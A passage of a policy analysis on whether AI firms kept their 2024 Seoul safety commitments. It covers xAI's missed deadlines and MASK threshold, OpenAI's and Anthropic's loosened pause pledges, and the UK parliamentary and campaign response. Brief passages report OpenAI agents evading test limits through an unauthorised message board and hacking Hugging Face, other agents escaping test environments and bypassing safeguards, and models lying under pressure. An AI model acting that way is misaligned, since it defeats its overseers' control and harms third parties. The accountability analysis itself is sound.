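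xAI planned to replace the draft within three months, by 10 May 2025. The date passed with no new version and no acknowledgement from the company. The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported the lapse for TechCrunch on 13 May. He wrote that xAI had published the draft in February at the AI Seoul Summit. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, made the same mistake a day later. In fact xAI agreed to the commitments in Seoul in May 2024 and published the draft as the Paris summit opened, almost nine months later.

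The error obscures which promise xAI broke. xAI set the 10 May deadline itself, separately from the Seoul commitments. If the February draft counts as a safety framework, xAI met the Seoul deadline and then broke a separate promise. If it doesn't, xAI missed the Seoul deadline by more than six months, because it did not publish a full version until 20 August (xAI, 2025). The second reading seems more accurate, because signatories had promised a framework that would demonstrate how they were developing their models responsibly. The draft could not demonstrate that, since it had no thresholds and applied to models that nobody had begun to build.

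In its August framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, spotted the discrepancy, and The Information reported it that autumn.

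xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. That is hard to square with the opening of the framework, which describes its subject as the release of "AI models such as Grok". Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do.

xAI came closest to plainly breaching paragraph IV when it released a model that had scored above the company's own threshold. Outsiders could detect this only because xAI had committed to a number, which most developers avoid doing. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting all of its peers' leading practices would score 54% on their criteria, three times the current median. Developers could therefore be more precise, but xAI's experience gives them a reason to stay vague.

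The limit may have had some effect later, since Gallagher reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking was just under it, at 49%. xAI (2025) rewrote the framework in December to comply with a new California law. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking threshold breaches to release decisions.

### Models released without a safety report

xAI was still between its draft and its full framework when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. It published no system card with the model, as Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July. xAI had not joined the White House pledges of 2023, so critics had to rely on the looser Seoul text. Even by that standard xAI was in a worse position than Google had been in April, because it had neither a report on Grok 4 nor a finished policy explaining how it would assess such a model.

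The criticism came partly from competitors. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* quotes safety researchers who also called the company's approach "completely irresponsible". They objected both to the missing system card and to Grok's recent posts, in which it made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Employees of rival companies have an interest in attacking xAI, but their own employers usually published system cards.

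OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in early February 2025, but published the tool's system card 22 days later. That month, OpenAI listed five system cards as evidence that it had kept its summit promises, and the one for Deep Research was not among them.

The delay mattered because OpenAI had concluded, in a passage METR quotes, that models like Deep Research, before the company added safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI, like Google, could reply that the Seoul text sets no date for publication. In April, Fortune mentioned the case as part of a wider decline, along with Meta's report on Llama 4, which critics found short and lacking in detail.

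Two more disputes arose in February 2026, both about whether a company's own rules applied to a release. On 12 February Google launched an updated version of its Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. Google later added that its further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

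A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. The timing fits, but a reasoning mode can also score higher by using more computation on each question, so the result doesn't confirm this. Either way, performance had risen sharply, and users had no safety results that reflected the improvement.

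OpenAI's dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model and first model overall that it classified as "High" in cyber capability. The problem was apparent from the safety report OpenAI published for the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability in any of the main risk categories needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, which here means the model causing severe harm on its own initiative. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it could not robustly measure.

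OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the rule appears in a table of research topics, in the row for long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response". But the rule's only stated condition is High capability. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as an argument staff can use to show that a model is safe. OpenAI's argument therefore fits naturally inside a safeguards report and doesn't justify omitting one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the wording was clear. There was no independent body that could have settled the question before the release.

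### Clauses that depend on rivals

A company can avoid such arguments by changing the rule in advance. In April 2025 OpenAI added a section to its framework on "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

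- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The reasoning is that once a poorly protected model is available elsewhere, people who want to do harm can use it instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less. This makes sense for misuse, but less so for a model that escapes its developer's control, because one developer's escaped model doesn't make another's any less dangerous.

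Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI announced it. The conditions do restrict OpenAI, which could not invoke the clause in secret without breaking its own policy. But staying somewhat safer than the least careful competitor is a low standard, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met each condition. Two months earlier, Google had similarly warned that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

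According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally by July 2026. Its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios cautioned that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Their opinions therefore call for some care, but the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, are plain from the companies' own policies.

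OpenAI has since shown that a developer may still pause training. In August 2026 it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI began rewriting its framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

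This is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a developer, but it is hard to separate the framework's effect from the break-in's. OpenAI had also written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the document before any model reached the critical level, but it seems to have started the update late.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind and had made the firmest promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it could not put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level.

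The policy was specific enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations. In October 2024 the company disclosed several small lapses, including a round of tests it finished three days late, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. For AI that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even the most powerful states could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security projects and close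 monitoring of its internal AI development, but no guarantee of safety.

Anthropic kept part of the old promise in an appendix, which was still in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July 2026. Under the appendix, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, for as long as the lead lasts. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. The promise therefore doesn't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, where delaying would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

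Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests could not reliably show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models had arrived by the time longer laboratory studies ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

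These reasons reflect a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. But every developer can make the same argument, including the careless ones, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. The argument also depends on whether Anthropic does more good than harm by staying at the frontier, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge.

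Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, made a more practical case for the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Still, a company has a motive not to find dangers if finding one means it must stop. The same pressure can also do good, and Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better protection against biological and chemical misuse.

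Anthropic added some duties in return. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it must get an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparison with rivals, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve. These measures give outsiders more information than the Seoul text requires, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop. In April 2026 the company clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit, which it could already do.

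### Whether paragraph IV permits the change

Paragraph IV's promise to stop has no exception for competitors' actions. Anthropic's policy no longer includes an equivalent promise outside the situations in the appendix, and OpenAI's clause could allow weaker safeguards than the company would otherwise require.

The companies' best defence is the preamble's clause on evolving approaches, which covers paragraphs I to VIII, including IV. Anthropic also explained itself at length on the day of the change. But the clause refers to approaches to meeting the three outcomes, the first of which is that companies manage risks effectively. Although a new method of keeping risks below a threshold is clearly a change of approach, reserving the right to go ahead above the threshold looks more like abandoning the aim. If the preamble allows that too, signatories can drop any of these paragraphs, and the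 Seoul text firmly requires only that they publish their reasons.

A company could also comply by redefining its thresholds. The text allows thresholds based on "other relevant risk factors", so a developer might call a risk intolerable only when its model adds substantially to the danger from other developers' models. OpenAI's condition about overall risk comes close to this. Anthropic has been more candid, promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total, so readers can at least see the gap between the company's conduct and its own recommendations.

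Anthropic's revision probably does not breach the Seoul commitments, because the preamble is so permissive, but it does remove the promise that made paragraph IV worth having. Rewriting the policy does not in itself break the paragraph in practice. For that, Anthropic would have to go ahead with a model whose risks it had itself judged too high. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others raced on, had not yet arisen.

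### The cases and their consequences

No case went beyond level 2, public criticism, on the five-level scale from the opening section. Watchdog groups and reporters noticed most of the shortfalls.

| Company | Promise | Shortfall | Who noticed | Response | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Zhipu and four others | Safety framework by 10 February 2025 | None by December 2025 | The Midas Project, METR | Mistral defended open models when criticised in 2026 | 2 |
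| xAI | Updated framework by 10 May 2025 | Published 102 days late | The Midas Project | No acknowledgement at the time | 2 |
| xAI | Public reporting on its frontier models | No safety report with Grok 4 | Fortune | Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI | 2 |
| xAI | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | AI Lab Watch | xAI said the limit did not cover coding models | 2 |
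| OpenAI | Public reporting on its frontier models | Deep Research card 22 days after release | Fortune | OpenAI published the card | 2 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards for models with High capability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without clearly meeting the standard | Gallagher, Adler, Mowshowitz | OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous | 2 |
| Google | Public reporting, including on outside testers | Gemini 2.5 Pro report late, testers unnamed for months | Reporters, PauseAI | Google published in stages and named testers in August 2025 | 1 and 2 |
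| Google | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | No new results published with Deep Think in February 2026 | Gallagher | Google cited earlier evaluations, then further tests | 2 |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that did not depend on rivals | Allowed itself to relax them if a rival's are weaker | OpenAI announced it | OpenAI set three conditions | 2 |
| Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Withdrew the unilateral promise in February 2026 | Anthropic announced it | Anthropic published its reasons; the Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse the change | 2 |

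## How governments and summit hosts responded

The British government helped collect the Seoul commitments, so it was the obvious party to object when a company fell short. In the summer of 2025, MPs asked ministers about compliance three times, twice naming Google. Ministers replied that they expected signatories to keep their promises but did not say whether Google had. This exchange counts as a question asked (level 1) on the five-level scale, well below an official reproach (level 3).

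Parliament pressed much harder in 2026, and by November two of its committees wanted new legislation. MPs and peers were reacting mostly to AI agents that had hacked other organisations' computers, or to the idea of voluntary rules in general, and broken pledges had little to do with it.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the UK, where Parliament publishes ministers' answers in full. Those answers show what ministers were willing to say in public, but little of what officials told companies in private. They also don't show whether South Korea, France, India or the United States ever criticized a company by name.

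### Three questions about the Seoul commitments

On 2 July 2025, Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, answered the first question, which was about holding discussions with Google. MPs tabled two more the same day, one on what the government was doing to help ensure that all signatories honoured their commitments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and the other on what assessment the secretary had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

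Clark answered both on 7 July in almost the words she had used five days earlier. All three answers open with the expectation that signatories will "stand by their agreements", then mention AISI's discussions with major developers about putting their safety frameworks into practice. The department evidently pasted the text, since all three contain the same typing error, "discussions will all major developers". In the two answers about Google, she added that the government welcomed the company's new framework for its attention to deception by AI models and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

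Clark did not really answer the blunter question. The full reply, available on Parallel Parliament, contains no assessment of Google's compliance. Clark also did not say in it whether the department had made an assessment and was keeping it private, or thought that judging compliance was not its job.

The department, which includes AISI, was better placed to judge than anyone outside Google. Its officials could find out whether and when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public did not learn this until late August. AISI may owe developers confidentiality about its tests, and ministers may have felt bound by that, but Clark could have told MPs so.

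A more charitable reading is that the government was complaining to Google in private. "Ongoing discussions" could include considerable pressure, and Google did give AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro, which it released that November. Private persuasion may have led to that access, but Google may also have granted it for its own reasons, and nothing on the public record shows which happened.

### Action by other governments

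In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic, a signatory, cut off access to two new models, Mythos and Fable, over security rather than its summit commitments. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the official record of a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, in which one peer said President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to make the models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. Another peer understood that security flaws had prompted the order. The minister confirmed that the models were by then unavailable worldwide.

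Nobody in that exchange linked the order to a summit commitment, so it does not count as a consequence of breaking one. The order shows that a government with legal powers can stop a release quickly when it wants to.

Two other authorities had contact with OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face that July, again over an incident rather than a summit pledge. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. California officials concluded that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

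The summits were no longer a likely place for anyone to check promises about severe risk. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, described the change approvingly after returning from New Delhi. He gave evidence to MPs and peers on 25 February, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026, uncorrected transcript). He recalled the talk at Bletchley as insular and concerned with very long-term risk. In India, he said, governments had discussed harms people were experiencing now, such as threats to children and violence against women and girls. Those harms are serious, but the Seoul commitments address different risks.

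### Why ministers said so little

No minister explained the restraint over Google, so the reasons have to be inferred from what ministers said about AI policy more broadly.

AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill probably influenced the government's response. If the government had publicly accused Google of breaking its commitments, AISI might have had to wait longer for access to the next Gemini model. In the Lords on 16 June 2026, the minister said that AISI had early access to developers' models because they respected it. On 3 December Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, wrote of AISI's "strong relationships" with developers in an answer published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see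 a model before release, or that a company will act when AISI's assessment differs from its own.

There is some evidence against this. AISI publishes findings that developers are unlikely to welcome, and it still gets access. One peer said in June that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, including weaknesses that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. Still, a technical finding is easier for a developer to accept than a minister's accusation of bad faith, and ministers seem not to have wanted to find out how a developer would react to such an accusation.

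The wish for investment is also well documented, but it explains the lack of legislation better than the silence about Google. On 25 July 2025, weeks after Clark's answers, another minister wrote that the government still intended to legislate on AI but would "minimise burden on businesses" (Twycross, 2025). In a Commons debate that December, a minister spoke of balancing growth and safety, and of almost £500 million for building AI in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A peer later said that the UK was motivated by fear of impeding growth and the US by fear of falling behind China (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But criticism places no burden on a business, so the wish for investment would explain the silence about Google only if ministers worried that criticism would drive investment away. None of these statements expresses that worry.

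Pressure from the US government is a plausible explanation, but it has the least evidence behind it. Eleven of the 20 signatories are American, and *Push for AI regulation mounts as talk of AI's "existential" risks go* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump was still resisting calls for a slowdown in September 2026. At the February hearing, Lord Rook, a member of the human rights committee, relayed what he called rumours that the UK's eagerness for a technology deal with the US was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan replied that the US was a key ally but that he had also spent time in South Korea and India, and had met the Australian, French and Norwegian ministers. None of this is evidence that the US government asked the UK to treat Google leniently, or that ministers held back because they expected US pressure.

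Government policy may explain more than any of these. Ministers favoured regulating AI mainly where it is used, through each sector's existing regulators. Narayan restated this position in an April 2026 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and described AISI's role as building evidence about risks.

At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked which British regulators could block an AI system from deployment. Narayan cited the legal conditions on automated decision-making, but said that in other areas regulators mostly check compliance after release. When she pointed out that medicines need approval first, he answered that AI was more like the internet. Under a policy of this kind, AISI studies models and regulators deal with harm, but no one is responsible for checking whether developers keep their promises. That would explain Clark's answers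 without assuming a hidden motive.

The Seoul text is loosely worded, which would have encouraged the same caution. It sets no date for safety reports and gives the UK no role in judging them, so a minister who declared Google in breach would have had to defend one reading of it.

### MPs and peers attack voluntary rules

Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. By 8 January 2026, a peer was complaining that the government had stalled and that companies did not know what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Over the next six months, members of both Houses argued that voluntary promises had failed.

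On 3 February, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, told the Lords that leading AI companies had "repeatedly made safety pledges they have then failed to keep", and asked when regulation would come. Lord Leong, answering for the government, did not dispute the charge or ask which companies she meant (Hansard, 2026). He said the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation and to keep the UK competitive. Viscount Colville then asked whether the UK would consider a law like California's, under which, he said, developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before release. Lord Leong agreed that more was needed, then talked about investment and AI skills.

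In the Commons on 20 May, an MP asked Narayan whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient. According to Westminster Brief, which republishes the record, Narayan listed the laws that already applied to AI and added that there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that". This fairly describes how the government treated the pledges, as an addition to existing law.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, then said that AISI's work before release had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that a number of those images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. This was a much firmer answer than Clark's on Google, because Google's safety report was covered only by a promise, not by a statute.

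Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again on 23 June, asking whether the UK would champion binding international obligations instead of relying on voluntary commitments that had "clearly failed to hold either Governments or developers to account". He also asked when the UK would ratify a Council of Europe convention on AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, spoke about the convention's flexibility but did not address his criticism of voluntary commitments (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

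In all these replies, ministers defended the government's approach, but none argued that the companies had kept their word. This may have been tactical, because a minister who vouched for the companies could soon be embarrassed. It still left the government in the awkward position of relying on promises it would neither enforce nor vouch for. Neither Berger nor Clement-Jones named a company or a clause, which made it easier for ministers to reply with general policy and still appear to have answered.

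### Letters after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, sent Narayan four questions about the incident in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Her last question was whether the government believed that companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident" or was considering statutory requirements.

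Narayan had by then joined the Cabinet Office under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Three days after Onwurah's letter, he made a written statement to the Commons, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He reported AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were exceeding that trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended.

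An escaped agent is not in itself a broken promise, since AISI, the government's own tester, also had an incident and had signed nothing at Seoul. The signatories promised to assess severe risks and keep them below their own thresholds. To show that OpenAI broke that promise in July, a critic would need to establish which threshold the agents crossed or which assessment OpenAI skipped. Onwurah did not attempt this in her letter, and instead asked whether the promises were enough.

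She had asked for a reply by 18 September, and on that day she received one that covered only part of her letter. She had also objected that Matt Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Clifford had resigned in the meantime, and McDonald (2026), the science minister, set out in detail how he would keep away from decisions affecting Anthropic until he left. McDonald wrote that Narayan would respond separately to the questions on AI safety.

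In a letter on 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, who had also asked about regulation, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This doesn't commit ministers to anything, but it expresses less confidence in existing rules than Narayan had in May.

He sounded less open to legislation at the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, where he argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence because its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but is unlikely to be committing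 a crime. Even if he were right, the argument would not help much, because almost all the frontier models that British people use come from abroad.

On 22 September, Byrne's committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. Its notice, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), lists possible questions. One is whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing, which concerns a central weakness of the Seoul text.

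All four sent representatives to the hearing on 13 October. They spoke after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns, and were followed by AISI and government officials. The hearing opened a long-term inquiry, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced the next day in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

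The hearing made developers face questions in public from people with a right to ask them, which the Seoul text does not do. In 2025, MPs had put their questions about Google to a minister instead. But the hearing came about because of agents and whistleblowers, and took place more than a year after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Two committees call for legislation

Two parliamentary reports that autumn criticised different things. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, covers discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress when an AI system causes harm. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. The committee wants an AI Bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for companies that damage people's rights. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed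 to address severe human rights risks posed by* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator with the "teeth" to enforce the rules.

Very little of this concerns the Seoul commitments, and a company could keep every promise it made there and still do all the damage the report describes. The committee complains that the law is patchy and that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

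The government had two months to respond and missed the 14 November deadline. Three days later, campaigners and academics complained to Burnham about the lack of a response in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They said the delay might be a sign that the government was overlooking human rights in its AI policy.

*Guardrails for growth*, which Byrne's committee published on 18 November, is much closer to the subject of the Seoul commitments. The committee wrote that the UK has no legislation for frontier AI safety and that AISI is not a regulator. It identified ten gaps, six of which concern things the signatories had promised in Seoul to do voluntarily.

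| Gap identified by the committee | Closest promise in the Seoul text |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds (II) |
| No statutory powers of access to models | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (I) |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part (VIII) |
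| Too little control over internal use, training and containment | Companies assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate" (I) |
| No proof of safety required before release | Companies assess models before deployment (I) and inform the public, with no date set (VII) |
| No mandatory incident reporting | None specific |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Companies stop if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds (IV) |
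| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | None specific |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | None |

In each of the six cases, the Seoul text leaves the decision to the company. The committee wants to take that decision away from companies, and wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. This objection is more basic than a complaint about broken promises, because it would apply even if every signatory had kept its promises.

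The committee's summary bases its claim of damaged trust on incidents in which agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It does not cite broken promises such as Google's late report and xAI's missed deadline. These would have supported the case, since they show voluntary disclosure failing even without an emergency.

The report also concedes that any British law would have limited reach, because firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The committee therefore wants an international convention on AI safety as well as domestic legislation.

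### Burnham's guardrails and Anthropic's refusal

Burnham took up several of the committee's themes on 30 November, when he appeared before the Commons committee chairs. He proposed four "guardrails", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt as a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's presidency in 2027. Under these, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should be a force for good and stay out of the wrong hands. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and he asked the companies to be transparent and responsible.

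Anthropic and Google had already promised transparency about severe risks thirty months earlier, at the Seoul summit, which a British government co-hosted. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the official announcement of the guardrails, does not mention the Seoul commitments or any company's record in keeping them. Burnham did ask for more than the Seoul text contains, particularly on incidents and independent checks. But the announcement treats openness as a new request, when he could have asked the companies to account for an existing promise.

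Byrne asked Andy Burnham whether AI companies would really accept his principles, citing METR's recent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had blacked out much of the evidence before publication. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the companies directly, and that some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

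Byrne had already written to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. A week later, Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Irish business, refused to give the committee the redacted material (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She wrote that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

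The refusal is probably consistent with the Seoul commitments, if they cover METR's report at all. Paragraph VII makes exceptions for risky and commercially sensitive information, and the only trusted actor it names for receiving such information is the company's home government, which for Anthropic is the US government.

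## What press coverage and activist campaigns achieved

The clearest result of press coverage and campaigning on the Seoul commitments came in August 2025, when Google told TIME that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Ministers had not told MPs this in July. Reporters and campaigners also noticed a missed deadline within days and may have prompted questions in Parliament, but there is little evidence that they changed how companies release models. By 2026 the main campaign groups were relying less on the Seoul text and more on existing laws and new ones they wanted passed.

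### How a campaign turns a pledge into pressure

Campaigners can use a pledge even if it has no complaints procedure, because they can quote it. They look for a promise that outsiders can check, document how the company fell short, find people whose complaints are hard to ignore, and give the story to a newspaper.

A missed commitment is much easier to identify when it has a deadline, and the Seoul text set the Paris summit as the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. The Midas Project built its Seoul Commitment Tracker around that date and graded all 16 original signatories. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades are the Midas Project's opinions, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

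xAI supplied a second date by setting its own deadline for a revised framework, and Wiggers covered The Midas Project's complaint about the lapse on the day the group made it.

PauseAI had a harder case to make against Google because it had no due date for safety reports to cite. It set out its evidence in a dated timeline with links, including archived copies of the model card's two April versions. Google had since replaced both versions, so without the copies readers would have struggled to check what had been missing.

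Much of the evidence came from reporters. TechCrunch obtained Google's explanation that the model was experimental. Fortune asked Google whether AISI had tested it, and PauseAI's claim of an explicit breach rests largely on Google's failure to answer. If no reporter had asked, the campaigners could have complained only about a gap in a model card. They used what the press had found in April to gather signatures, then gave the story to TIME as an exclusive in August.

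### PauseAI's campaign against Google

Two men held PauseAI's first demonstration in King's Cross, the part of London where DeepMind has its offices, in 2023. The group expected more than 100 people at its demonstration there on 30 June 2025, according to Foot's Islington Tribune article *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. PauseAI called the event its biggest protest yet in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025).

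The organisers' message was "Stick to your commitments", and their event page listed the same three demands that parliamentarians would sign two months later. PauseAI also wrote on that page that its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier AI development. Asking for much less than that was good tactics, because someone who thinks a moratorium is absurd can still agree that a company should do what it promised.

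The protesters' narrow message about the Seoul promises did not come through well in the local coverage. Loubser's article on their mock trial outside Google's offices, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, gave the promises two sentences and far more space to extinction and job losses. One protester, who had flown in from Philadelphia, warned that without regulation AI would kill the newspaper's readers, their children and everyone they had ever met. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it would "continue to evolve" its testing and reporting, but did not mention AISI.

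The letter focused more closely on the promises. Volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign it, and PauseAI UK published a list of 63 signatories from five legislative chambers.

| Chamber | Signatories | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 | 650 |
| House of Lords | 22, including two bishops | Over 800 |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 | 129 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 | 90 |
| Welsh Parliament | 7 | 60 |

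Fourteen of the "60 U.K. lawmakers" were MPs, about one in fifty of the House of Commons. A reader who saw the phrase in a headline could easily have assumed all 60 were. Eight of the 14 were all the MPs from two small parties, the Greens and Plaid Cymru, and only three belonged to Labour, the governing party. Another 27 signatories sat in the devolved legislatures, where they could not question the UK's technology secretary.

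The letter had support from more than ten parties, but not the kind that worries a government. Its better-known signatories helped make up for this. They included former defence secretary Des Browne, former science minister George Freeman and digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

PauseAI UK targeted Google because DeepMind is in London, although xAI was a worse offender and still had no safety report at all for Grok 4. Location is a better reason than it sounds, since a company with its AI headquarters in London has more cause to answer British parliamentarians than one in California does, and volunteers can reach its front door. Google also had more of a reputation to lose. Hassabis has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, and people are more likely to notice a lapse at a company they expected better from.

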